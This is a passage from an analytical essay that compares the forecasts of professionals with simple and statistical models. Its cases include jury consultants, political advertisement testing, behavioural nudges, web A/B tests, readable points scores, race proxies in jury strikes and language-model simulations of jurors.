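where 1.16 is the number of standard deviations by which the best of five beats the average. A consultant with $r$ = 0.1 adds 0.06 points. An experiment large enough to reach $r$ = 0.8 adds 0.46, more than a third of the average advertisement's whole effect. Hewitt and colleagues calculate from their own simulations that campaigns should spend over 10 per cent of their media budgets on such tests. (Two of the authors co-founded Swayable, the company that sold these experiments. The team also expects effects to be much smaller outside a survey.)

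### Behavioural scientists against "it does nothing"

Behavioural scientists advise governments and companies on how to get people to exercise, save or get vaccinated. Their usual tool is the nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a well-timed reminder. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reexamined five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists had predicted the results of experiments.

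In the first three studies, Bowen's rule was that no treatment would have any effect. In the fourth study, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 payment schemes. The economists saw the scores for no pay, for 1 cent per 100 points and for 10 cents per 100 points, and predicted the other 15. Bowen drew straight lines between the three known scores, as if people cared only about the payment they could expect. In the fifth study, psychologists estimated how likely 44 published findings were to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and Bowen's rule was to answer 50 per cent every time.

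| What the scientists predicted | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result | Scientists' squared error | Simple rule's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week, from 53 nudges | 90 | 2.5 | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people, from 22 text messages | 24 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.2 | 4.8 |
| Rise in the target behaviour, in percentage points, from 126 trials by nudge units | 237 | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.6 | 7.5 |
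| Points scored in the key-pressing task | 213 | – | – | 49,884 | 34,639 |
| Chance that a published finding replicates | 76 | 54% | 32% | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The scientists were clearly worse than the rule in every row except the fourth, where the difference could be chance. The economists' key-pressing forecasts were better than the table suggests. People scored around 2,000 points in that task, and the typical economist was off by about 220, compared with about 190 for the straight line. The line also assumes that people work as hard for a charity as for themselves, and a version that assumes they don't care about the charity only tied with the economists.

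Bowen also fitted a regression to the replication results, and it scored 0.23. He says this wasn't a fair comparison, because the psychologists hadn't seen those results. Fitting to the results didn't help much, though, since always answering 32 per cent would have scored about 0.22.

### Could the scientists still pick the best treatment?

Scientists who exaggerate effects can have a large squared error even if they know which treatments work best. If a treatment's true effect is $x$ and a scientist predicts $kx$, the squared error is $(k-1)^2x^2$. Predicting no effect gives an error of $x^2$, which is smaller whenever $k$ is above 2. The average forecast was about 2.1 times the average effect for the flu messages, 3.1 times for the nudge-unit trials and 15 times for the gym. A scientist who ranked the treatments perfectly but exaggerated by these amounts would have had a larger error than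 someone predicting no effect in all three cases.

The rule that nothing works can't rank messages for a client who has already decided to send one. The rule is also wrong. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) reports that all 22 flu messages significantly outperformed sending no message in an experiment on nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers. A health agency that believed the rule would have sent nothing and missed about two vaccinations per 100 people. The scientists' forecasts scored much worse than the rule but would have led to the better decision.

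Splitting Bowen's figures into squared bias and scatter shows that the errors also had different causes. Bias accounts for 89 per cent of the squared error in the gym study, where scientists overestimated the effect of all 53 nudges, but only 9 per cent in the flu study. The rest of the flu study's error is scatter, mostly disagreement among the 24 forecasters, though a few wild guesses could have produced much of it. Averaging the 24 forecasts would have removed most of the scatter and left an error of roughly 6, not far from the rule's 4.8. Averaging would hardly have helped in the gym study.

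Bowen measured how far off the forecasts were and not how well they ranked the treatments, but newer studies give some evidence on ranking:

- *Politicizing mask-wearing* had 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about wearing masks. The forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. All three groups overestimated the effects.
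- *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* reports that researchers' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.61 with the observed effects. Among 223 people recruited at the University of Auckland, the figure for first attempts was 0.38.
- *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* splits the professionals up. Practitioners caught more of the treatments that worked and were better at naming the best ones, while academics caught more of the failures and were better at naming the worst.

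A correlation of 0.61 would be very useful to a client, worth six times as much as a correlation of 0.1 by the formula above. So Bowen's result is good evidence that behavioural scientists exaggerate, but it doesn't show that their advice about which treatment to choose is useless. How well they rank treatments probably depends on how different the treatments are. Most people could guess that 10 cents motivates more than 1 cent, but it is much harder to predict which of two polite text messages will work better.

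### Why professionals expect too much

Bowen offers several reasons for the optimism. People who doubt that behavioural science works are less likely to make a career of it, and people in the field want to believe in their work. They also learn from journals that prefer large, significant results. Bowen cites an estimate that the academic literature overstates the effects of nudges by a factor of six.

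In an extreme example, a journal article reported that rounding the square corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55 per cent, based on fewer than 1,000 visits. *A/B Testing Throwdown* describes how Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer helped two Norwegian shopping sites repeat the test on more than 4 million users. The rate of adding items to the basket was 0.56 per cent higher with rounded buttons, about a hundredth of the published effect and not statistically significant.

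Kohavi and colleagues had invited the public to predict the result, and the forecasters knew in advance that the researchers doubted the published figure. Of 115 predictions, 20 were exactly zero and another 30 were above zero but no higher than 0.5 per cent, so more than 40 per cent of the forecasters expected an effect of about the right size. People who have seen many such tests, and who are told to distrust a published result, can evidently avoid the exaggeration.

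Experience seems to help only a little without that warning. In the nudge-unit study, scientists who had run more than five trials overestimated effects by 2.2 percentage points, about 1.4 points less than those who had run none. Bowen couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance. Most forecasts would probably improve if forecasters started by assuming almost no effect and adjusted upwards, as Bowen suggests.

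### A year of social trends

Forecasting a trend is a different task because the professional can see the trend's history. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave teams of scientists about three years of monthly data on 12 American trends, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams, including some from the first round, used newer data to forecast the remaining six months.

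The researchers compared the professionals with 802 members of the public who had the same data, and with three crude statistical methods. One predicts the historical average, one extends a straight line, and one, a "random walk", starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn at random from the past.

On average the scientists did no better than the public. They were more accurate than the public on life satisfaction, political polarisation and two measures of gender bias, though a stricter analysis found strong evidence only for life satisfaction. In the first round the scientists significantly beat all three statistical methods on one of the 12 trends. In the second they did so on five, but on political polarisation they were clearly worse than the straight-line forecast.

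The first round was unusually hard because the data stopped in March 2020, just as the pandemic began. Many teams seem to have assumed that the latest values would continue. The statistical methods had the same problem, but the scientists could have considered how a pandemic affects people.

About half of the teams relied only on intuition or theory, and they were less accurate than the teams that used the historical data. In the first round, only the teams using data beat the public. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams with members who had published on a topic were somewhat more accurate, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. So expertise helped a little here, mostly when teams started from the data.

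### Picking the winning web page

People who test two versions of a web page on real visitors see the results, sometimes within weeks. By Kahneman and Klein's standard for trusting intuition, that feedback should make it easier for them to learn than for jury consultants.

Dooskin showed 50 pairs of pages from past tests to 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience and asked which page had won. All 50 results were statistically significant, and the original page had won exactly half of them. The practitioners were right 48.5 per cent of the time (kappa −0.03). Their most confident answers were no better, at 49.3 per cent.

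Yet they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53, so any two of them picked the same page about three times in four. They evidently shared ideas about what makes a good page, but in these tests those ideas were unrelated to what visitors did.

A majority vote did not help, and got 24 of the 50 pairs right. Voting helps when each person is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. If fifteen independent experts were each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right 79 per cent of the time. Dooskin's experts made the same mistakes, so together they were worth fewer than two independent opinions. But even fifteen independent experts would have gained nothing by voting if each was right only half the time.

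The result is imprecise because it is based on 50 pairs. The confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.24 to 0.17, and the upper end corresponds to being right about 58 or 59 per cent of the time.

The balanced sample also made the task harder than a practitioner's normal work. In the whole library the new version won 76 per cent of the time, so to get 25 wins for the original, Dooskin had to include a much larger share of failed redesigns than usual. Practitioners who share the designers' taste will tend to choose the same redesigns that the designers wrongly expected to win. The experts would probably choose correctly more often on an ordinary mix of tests, but a kappa near zero means their choices here didn't separate winners from losers.

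### Counter-evidence from other tests

GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions* disputes the idea that nobody can predict these tests. It covers 70,149 guesses on a public website, of which about 59 per cent were right, and treats 50 per cent as chance. But GoodUI doesn't report how often the new version won. In a library like Dooskin's, someone who can't tell winners from losers, but picks the new version two-thirds of the time, would be right

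$$0.76 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.24 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.59$$

of the time. So 59 per cent may show no skill at all.

The same problem affects GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study*, in which more than 100 professionals made 1,391 guesses about the size of the effects in 13 tests. They got the direction right about 64 per cent of the time. Ten of the 13 effects were positive, so always guessing "up" would have been right about 77 per cent of the time. Averaging five people's guesses reduced the typical error from about 2.8 to 2.3 percentage points, and adding more people did nothing further, because everyone leaned the same way. (GoodUI sells data from such tests, which are worth more if past results help to predict new ones.)

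Dooskin's main outside evidence is a survey by Ron Kohavi, who ran experiments at Microsoft. More than 200 practitioners guessed the results of eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody won it, and the average score was 2.3, or 29 per cent. Dooskin credits the survey to Kohavi's "practitioner materials" accompanying a 2020 textbook, not to a separate study, and doesn't mention how many answers people could choose from. That matters because random guessing would average four out of eight with two options and 2.7 with three.

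People in Kohavi's training course could guess that the first page would win, that the second would win, or that there was no real difference. GoodUI analysed about 700 of these guesses and found that 48 per cent were right, well above the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Kohavi chose some of the tests because they were hard to guess, though GoodUI notes that some may also have been well known. Professionals therefore scored slightly below chance in the survey and well above it in the course, although both samples came from the same teacher. The most likely reason is that results from a handful of hand-picked tests depend more on which tests were chosen than on the professionals' ability, so the survey is weak support for Dooskin's claim that people guess at chance level.

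### The AI that could decline to answer

Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of web test results, so it has an interest in showing that human experts predict them poorly, but its own results for the AI are modest. The team showed screenshots of both pages to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, 16 to 20 times for each test and counted its choices. Across 330 tests the model's kappa was 0.14, just detectably above chance. On the 150 tests with statistically significant results it was 0.11, and the interval included zero.

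The model did better when it could abstain. Counting a prediction only when one page led by at least 60 per cent of the votes, such as 16 to 4, left about half the tests. On the significant tests in that half, the model's kappa was 0.31, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.56. This makes sense if a few tests have obvious winners and the rest are close to coin flips, because skipping those removes wrong answers without losing much information.

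The evidence for that gain is weak. The team picked the 60 per cent cut-off after trying four settings. The stricter version, which required a unanimous vote, did slightly worse than chance in Dooskin's locked test. Unanimity also means little in itself, because the model's 20 votes mostly repeat one answer. When the team compared 31 of the model's unanimous predictions with an earlier run, all 31 were the same, including the mistakes.

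Changing the model didn't help either. On the same 159 tests, a version that cost 2.8 times as much had a kappa of 0.18, against 0.21 for the cheaper one. The two versions agreed with each other at 0.74, a pattern similar to that of the human experts. Dooskin suggests that people and models have absorbed the same conventional wisdom about web design.

The study also included something like a simple model, which predicted each test's winner from how the same type of change had done in the library's other tests. Its kappa was 0.015, about the level of chance.

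### When the cues say little

In the jury study, the random forest predicted jurors well, with a kappa of 0.63, so the questionnaire clearly contained information that the consultants had missed. But for web pages and political advertisements, the simple models fail along with the experts. In the lens model, $R_e$ is close to zero for these tasks, so any expert who works from those cues does badly, however skilled.

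The information available probably explains much of the difference. Jurors' questionnaires give their own opinions on the subject of the case they will decide, while a screenshot or slogan contains no information about the people who will see it. Its effect also depends on the audience and the timing, as the change in what worked between the 2018 and 2020 elections suggests.

Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the advertisements' true effects did differ, so some were better than others even though their features didn't predict which. A better model might pick up something that coded features miss. Verdicts from 273 mock jurors help to predict the 274th, but until there is a better model for advertisements, the results of 600 of them help little in predicting the next one, so the campaign has to test it.

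Professionals are therefore more useful for writing messages than for ranking them before a test. A test can only find the best of the messages it is given, so someone still has to write them. In 2012 an employee of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, proposed lengthening the headlines of advertisements by adding the first line of the text below. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the textbook that Dooskin cites, recounts that colleagues gave the idea a low priority and left it for more than six months. A developer finally tried it because it was easy to code, and it became the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history. One example doesn't show that the company's rankings were usually wrong, but it does show that a bad ranking can delay a valuable idea that would have been easy to test.

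## How cheap and transparent are the models?

Murthy and colleagues recommend predictive models like theirs partly because they consider them cheap, simple and transparent. They argue that consulting fees put jury advice out of reach of public defenders and many small firms. The models do look cheap compared with a private consulting firm, though probably not compared with a consultant who charges what the courts pay. The claim about transparency is weaker, because neither model produces a rule that a lawyer can read.

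### What one case costs

Murthy and colleagues don't publish a budget, saying only that they paid their mock jurors in line with minimum-wage laws. The estimate below is for a study of the same size, based on assumed costs of $15 per mock juror and $200 per hour of professional time.

| Item | Assumed amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the questionnaire and case summary | 20 hours | $4,000 |
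| Mock jurors | 410 people | $6,150 |
| Fitting and checking the model | 10 hours | $2,000 |
| Computing | a few minutes on a laptop | almost nothing |
| Total | | $12,150 |

This cost is well below the tens of thousands of dollars that Lat reports for a consulting firm, but the firm's fee also covers work that no model does, such as coaching the lawyers on strategy.

Consultants are paid much less in publicly funded defence work. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Notice Regarding CJA Service Provider Rates* (2025) sets a rate of $200 for jury consultants, presumably per hour, since a Ninth Circuit table lists hourly rates of $150 to $225. At $200 an hour, a consultant who spent eight hours on the case materials and five minutes on each of 40 questionnaires would cost about $2,300. The model's price hardly depends on how many jurors it classifies, so it would be cheaper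 than the consultant only after about 630 questionnaires. Even the ten-day jury selection in Joan Little's trial went through only a little over 200 people.

For a single ordinary trial, then, a client may well pay more for the model than for consultants, but would get more accurate predictions. With three strikes, a client would waste about 0.6 of a strike on friendly jurors using the random forest and about one using the consultants. Paying an extra $10,000 to save less than half a strike could make sense in a lawsuit over millions of dollars, but not in one over $50,000.

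The mock jurors account for half the bill, and the client has to pay for new ones in the next case. The questions that the forest relied on most may be of little use in a lawsuit over a defective car. Labels can even go out of date during a lawsuit. If the judge excludes a damaging email that the mock jurors had read, their verdicts reflect evidence that the real jury won't see.

Changing the questions costs far less. If the judge rejects half of the proposed questionnaire, the team can drop those answers from the data and refit the model the same afternoon, because the mock jurors' verdicts are still valid. It therefore makes sense to ask mock jurors more questions than the court is likely to allow.

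A client might also need fewer labels with some newer models, which come already trained on other tables and predict directly from a small set of labelled cases. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares them with older methods on loan defaults, using the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With 750 loans, a pretrained model called TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and a logistic regression scored 0.673. The gain was bigger on the harder problem of predicting how much of a loan the lender would lose. With 130 loans, TabPFN-3 explained 45 per cent of the variation and a linear regression explained 17 per cent.

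That could cut the largest item in the budget. But TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, so a lawyer would have to correct its probabilities before relying on them. Nobody can read its calculation, either.

### Running a model again and reading it

Anyone with Murthy and colleagues' data, code and random settings could rebuild their forest and get the same 137 predictions. This is an advantage over consultants, whose judgment no one else can run, but it doesn't make the forest's workings easy to understand.

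*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) uses a forest of 100 trees as its "black box", the opaque model that a readable one is supposed to replace. The forest is hard to read because it is so large. If each tree sorts jurors into 30 groups, the forest contains 3,000 rules, and every prediction combines 100 of them. The importance scores don't help much, because they don't show which answers count against a juror, or in combination with which others.

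A spreadsheet can repeat the whole nearest-neighbour calculation, but the model has no rule to read. A lawyer who asks why it predicts a defence verdict gets a list of earlier jurors who gave similar answers and found for the defence. The list doesn't show which of the 29 features mattered.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts readable methods by how much a person can follow. A person can work through the entire calculation of a small decision tree. In a regression, each weight has its own meaning. Nearest neighbours fall into the weakest group, where a person can understand the procedure but not what the model has learned.

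### A juror score on a card

A regression on the jury questionnaire would fit on one line of a spreadsheet. A points score is even simpler and fits on a card. The score below is an invented example that uses questions adapted from the study.

| Question | Answer and points for the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| People who sue companies mostly want money | agree 0, neutral 1, disagree 2 |
| Companies would never fire a good employee unfairly | agree 0, neutral 1, disagree 2 |
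| Human resources departments exist to protect the company | agree 1, otherwise 0 |
| Success at work comes mostly from merit | disagree 1, otherwise 0 |
| Have you ever lost a job unfairly? | yes 1, no 0 |

Each point doubles the odds of a plaintiff verdict, and a total of three points means an even chance. If $S$ is the total, the probability is

$$P(\text{plaintiff}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,3-S}}$$

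| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a plaintiff verdict | 11% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

For example, a juror might disagree that people sue for money (2), be neutral about unfair firing (1), think human resources protects the company (1), believe in merit (0) and never have lost a job unfairly (0). These answers total 4, which gives a 67 per cent chance of a plaintiff verdict. If the juror then says in court that most people who sue are after money, the total falls to 2 and the chance to 33 per cent. The lawyer can work out the new total and chance while the juror is still talking.

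Rounding the weights of a regression to make a points score loses some accuracy. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build the score directly. Their program repeatedly finds the cut-off on one question that most reduces the remaining error, and adds a rule that gives a small number of points for it. It then merges all the rules that use the same cut-off. In their score for heart failure, smoking adds 1.1 points, which roughly triples the risk, and being 70 or older adds 1.6 points compared with being under 50.

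Their scores for yes-or-no outcomes used 17 rules on average, compared with 41 for AutoScore, an established method. A 17-rule card is longer than the invented one, but a person can still check every line.

A readable score is still easy to misread. Georgantas and Richiardi warn that the points measure contributions to a prediction, not causal effects. A question may also get few points just because it overlaps with another, as with the forest's importance scores.

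### What readable models give up

Georgantas and Richiardi tested their scores on four yes-or-no outcomes against logistic regression and boosted trees, a long sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. These are the AUCs:

| Outcome | Points score | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness in the UK Biobank health study | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.756 |
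| Heart disease | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.801 |

The points score trailed the boosted trees by 0.003 to 0.025. If the model's scores follow bell curves with the same spread in two groups of equal size, the largest gap corresponds to about two percentage points of accuracy, or three jurors out of 137. Logistic regression beat the points score on three of the four outcomes and beat the boosted trees on one.

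Other recent comparisons mostly agree. Billa and colleagues ran seven readable methods on 79 tables with yes-or-no outcomes and found no stable ranking, except that one additive model had a slight lead and a crude method called naive Bayes did poorly. They didn't include a forest, so their study doesn't measure how much accuracy readable methods lose. But nearest neighbours did about as well as logistic regression in their tests, and in the jury study it finished only three jurors behind the forest. In the credit data, logistic regression trailed boosted trees by 0.004 at 750 loans.

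*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller loss of accuracy, at most 0.12 percentage points, on 55 tables. The method changes a pretrained model so that each prediction is a weighted vote of the training cases, with visible weights. As with nearest neighbours, a reader can see which cases contributed to a prediction, but not why they count as similar, because a neural network decides that.

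*How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (2025) reports that random forests and boosted trees classified 85 to 87 per cent of heart-disease patients correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the simpler logistic regression. If the gap were the same for jurors, logistic regression would get five to eight more of them wrong.

In theory, such gaps should be unusual when people are hard to predict. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), many different models can predict about equally well when outcomes are noisy. If simple formulas can roughly approximate complicated ones, some of those models will be simple. Jury verdicts seem noisy enough for this to apply, but the argument depends on the approximation being close, and nobody has checked that for jurors.

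Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables larger than the jury study's 273 training rows. *PMLBmini* (2024) noted the lack of an extensive comparison on tables of 500 rows or fewer. *Squeezing Lemons with Hammers* (2024) found that logistic regression did about as well as more complex models on 55 per cent of 44 small tables, so the choice of model still mattered on many of them. A reasonable guess for the jury data is that a readable model would predict up to eight fewer jurors correctly. Eight fewer would still leave it with 104 right, nine more than the consultants.

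### When an opinion stands in for race

A readable score lets the lawyers on both sides and the judge see which answers led to a strike. This matters because *Batson v. Kentucky* lets a lawyer object if they suspect the other side of striking jurors for their race. The other side must then give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. A later case extended the rule to sex.

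A model that leaves out race can still treat racial groups differently, because opinions can correlate with race. In an invented example, a panel has 30 white and 10 Black jurors, and half of the white jurors but only a fifth of the Black jurors agree that diversity programmes give some groups an unfair advantage. A defence lawyer in a discrimination suit might want to strike those who disagree. That would remove 15 of the 30 white jurors and 8 of the 10 Black jurors, so a Black juror would be much more likely to be struck, although the score includes no question about race.

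Murthy and colleagues found that adding race and gender to their models did not change accuracy, and they read this as a sign that the models' success comes from attitudes. But accuracy would also stay the same if race were related to the verdicts and the attitude questions already captured that relationship. A more direct test would be to predict each juror's race from the attitude answers alone. Another would be to compare how often the model marks Black and white jurors as risky for each side, and how often it is wrong about each group. Murthy and colleagues did neither, and they say that removing protected characteristics isn't enough to make a model lawful.

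With a points score, a team can at least see which questions might cause a fight over strikes and measure how much accuracy it would lose by removing them. It can delete the question on diversity programmes, refit the score, and count how many more jurors it gets wrong. A client might accept two more errors to avoid the fight. The number of extra errors could be higher in this lawsuit, since three questions about race and diversity made up 42 per cent of the forest's importance.

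A written scorecard can also help either side in court. If a lawyer struck everyone with two points or fewer, whatever their race, the card is decent evidence that the reason was honest. If the lawyer struck a Black juror with two points but kept a white juror with two, the card is evidence that it wasn't. A consultant's hunch leaves no such record. But the card can't show why the lawyer chose those questions, which a judge often needs to know. It also can't settle whether it is acceptable to strike people for an opinion that one race holds far more often than another.

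### What a language model knows without labels

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could remove the biggest cost because they can predict how a juror will vote without any verdicts from the case. A lawyer could describe the juror and the lawsuit and ask the model for a prediction.

Gao and colleagues measured how useful such predictions are by asking GPT-4 to answer as people in a long-running American household survey. They turned each person's details into a short description, such as a 37-year-old married man in Tennessee with one child. To guard against memorised answers, they used data released in October 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023. They then calculated the equivalent sample size, which is the number of labelled cases an ordinary model needs to match GPT-4.

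| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Cases needed by a regression | Cases needed by a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (typical miss) | at least 20 | at least 17 |
| Owning or renting a home | 24% wrong | at least 676 | at least 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The figures are the lower bounds of 95 per cent confidence intervals, so the true numbers could be higher. At $15 a case, information from GPT-4 would save about $9,000 of data collection on home ownership and about $300 on wages.

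GPT-4 was right about smoking 77 per cent of the time, but most people don't smoke, so always guessing "non-smoker" would also be right most of the time. Gao and colleagues couldn't rule out that a model trained on a single person would do as well as GPT-4.

None of these outcomes is a judgment, so it is hard to say whether verdicts would be more like home ownership or smoking. General knowledge about age, marriage and income probably helps a lot in predicting who owns a home, but it may not help much in predicting who will believe a particular sacked worker. GPT-4 is also old by now. Gao and colleagues got broadly similar results from two versions of Llama 3, but we can't infer much about current models from that.

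Someone could use the jury data to test a current language model directly, by giving it the same case materials and the 137 test questionnaires and counting how many verdicts it gets right. Like the consultants, the model would have read about the case but seen no verdicts from it. This test would fill the empty cell in the four-cell design, at a tiny fraction of the cost of 273 mock jurors. If the language model got 95 right, a client would have little reason to pay a consultant to sort questionnaires, though the forest would still be more accurate.

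### Simulated people against real ones

*This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review by Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), describes the closest existing test on individuals. Researchers interviewed 1,000 people in depth, gave the interviews to a language model, and asked it to answer a social survey as each person would. The model predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced them two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80 per cent of their answers (a hypothetical figure), the model would have predicted 68 per cent correctly. However, a jury questionnaire contains much less information than an in-depth interview.

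Simulated groups have a different weakness. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues discuss, covering 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but they produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. Both figures are maximums and may come from different models. If one model had both rates, a client could learn nothing from its finding an effect, because it would find one about as often whether or not people had shown one. The simulated effects were also too large, as were behavioural scientists' forecasts.

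Using the results of real experiments may be safer than relying on a language model's memory. The program in *ExAtlas* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the effect of a new experiment as a weighted average of the effects in similar earlier ones, and makes no prediction if none are similar enough. It got the direction right in 568 of 590 cases (96 per cent). It also ranked the effects well, with rank correlations of 0.83 in management and psychology and 0.71 in education. But it made predictions for only 20 per cent of the experiments in management and psychology and 34 per cent of those in education. Like the AI judge of web pages, it does better by skipping the hard cases. A client can also look up the experiments behind each prediction, which isn't possible with that judge.

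Simulated juries already have customers. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, reports that some lawyers use language models to rehearse trials and rewrite what they plan to tell the jury. To see how such juries behave, Wu built a benchmark called JuryBench. It has 500 contested criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed, along with 12 invented jurors whose politics run from very conservative to very liberal. Twenty language models played each juror, with and without a statement from the defendant, and gave 432,000 verdicts in all. (The design as Wu describes it would give 480,000, and 432,000 is what 18 models would produce.)

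A defence lawyer might use a simulated jury to decide whether the client should make an emotional statement. The answer depends on which model the lawyer happens to use. On a scale of severity from 0 to 15, the statement made verdicts more lenient with five of the models and harsher with the other fifteen:

| Model | Average change in severity after the statement |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 more lenient |
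| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.05 more lenient |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.05 harsher |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.06 harsher |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.11 harsher |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.39 harsher |
| Qwen3 | 0.59 harsher |

Two models from the same company can give results in opposite directions, as the two Gemini models do. Most of the differences are small, but at most one direction can be right for a given group of real jurors.

Wu thinks the simulations reflect what psychologists have found about human juries. For instance, the statement left roughly 70 to 85 per cent of verdicts unchanged, and research suggests that most jurors make up their minds early. This is weak evidence of realism because Wu set the models, where possible, to give nearly the same output each time, so they would tend to repeat a verdict anyway. The finding that ideology shapes verdicts is also partly a result of the setup, since each juror's description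 includes a political score. Most importantly, no human jurors judged these cases, so JuryBench can show that models disagree but not which is closest to real people.

In one experiment with real judges to compare against, a language model differed from them by being more correct. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The researchers varied whether the description made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent and ignored the sympathy, as law students had done. The federal judges did let sympathy influence them. Someone who wanted a fair decision might prefer GPT-4o, but someone who wanted to predict those judges would have been misled by it. The same could happen with jurors, whose less respectable reasons are exactly what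 a consultant is paid to anticipate. (GPT-4o is an old model too, and newer ones may imitate people better when told to.)

Even an accurate language model would be less open than a forest. Its owner can change or withdraw it, so others may not be able to repeat last year's prediction. Wu also notes that a lawyer can't justify a strike with an unsupported finding from a language model.

Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulations with a smaller sample of real people. Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of 2,000 simulated jurors will find for the plaintiff. The researchers also have 100 real people acting as mock jurors. The model predicted that 55 of them would find for the plaintiff, but only 45 did. The model's forecast for this group was 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 50 per cent. The estimate becomes more precise as the model's predictions get closer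 to real people's decisions. A bad model adds little precision but doesn't bias the estimate.

This correction gives the average verdict, which helps a team decide whether to settle but not which jurors to strike. For individual jurors, the team could add the language model's prediction to a logistic regression alongside the questionnaire answers and fit it to the mock jurors' verdicts. A weight near zero on the prediction would show that it added nothing useful to the questionnaire answers.

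## What does losing to a model say about a claim to be scientific?

Consultants can lose to a model and still be good at their job. Whether the loss damages their claim to be scientific depends on what they meant by "scientific", a word with several meanings.

| Claim | What would refute it | Result in the January jury study |
|---|---|---|
| "I predict better than chance" | Doing no better than the majority-class rule over enough cases | The consultants beat the rule, 95 to 78 |
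| "I predict better than an ordinary person" | Laypeople doing as well with the same cues | No laypeople took part |
| "I predict better than a cheap rule" | A simple model or a points score doing as well | The consultants lost to the forest, 95 to 112 |
| "My method is scientific" | Nobody has tested it, nobody else can repeat it, or nobody knows how often it fails | The contest supplied one test and one error rate |

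Losing to the forest directly weakens only the claim to beat a cheap rule. It doesn't quite refute even that claim, because Murthy and colleagues didn't test a rule that a client could apply without running a mock jury.

The loss also doesn't show how consultants compare with ordinary people. If a hundred members of the public had averaged 82 correct predictions out of 137, the consultants' 95 would be good evidence of expertise, however well the forest did, but if the public had also averaged 95, the consultants' training would have added nothing to common sense. Researchers could easily run this comparison, since the questionnaires and verdicts already exist. Consultants might do no better than the public, as campaign professionals did when predicting which messages persuade.

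The claim to have a scientific method doesn't depend on whether the consultants beat a model. Murthy and colleagues measured the three consultants' error rate, which the profession mostly lacks. It was 31 per cent, and the true figure for these three is probably between 24 and 39 per cent.

Suppose a consultant adds up each juror's answers to ten published questions, tells clients that the sum misclassifies about 30 per cent of jurors, and invites anyone to check. A forest with an error rate of 18 per cent would beat this method without making it any less scientific. Joan Little's defence team took advice from a psychic. If the psychic's ratings had reliably predicted verdicts better than the county survey, the lawyers would have been right to use them, but nobody could have explained why they worked, taught the method to someone else or known when to expect it to fail.

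### Who has to prove it?

Murthy and colleagues take their main argument about the profession from a 2004 article by Lecci and colleagues. Trial consulting is esoteric, and each consultant does it differently, so clients can't judge the reasoning. The profession therefore has to show that its advice works, which it can do only through systematic, quantitative tests, not stories about past successes. The argument also seems to assume that consultants claim their advice works, charge for it and are best placed to collect the evidence.

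Murthy and colleagues add that the field has no routine benchmarks, replications or agreed standards of performance, and they doubt that current practice deserves the label "scientific". Their objection rests on these missing tests, so it would apply even if the consultants had predicted better than the models. They say that they aren't criticising the consultants' expertise as such.

This is a strong argument against the label "scientific" but a weaker one against hiring a consultant, because a lack of good evidence doesn't show a lack of skill. Trial lawyers don't prove their worth in controlled experiments either, and few people object, since lawyers don't claim that advocacy is a science.

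Anyone who sells a model bears the same burden of proof. Murthy and colleagues have tested their forest on one lawsuit, so a company that offered it for product-liability trials would also be making an untested claim.

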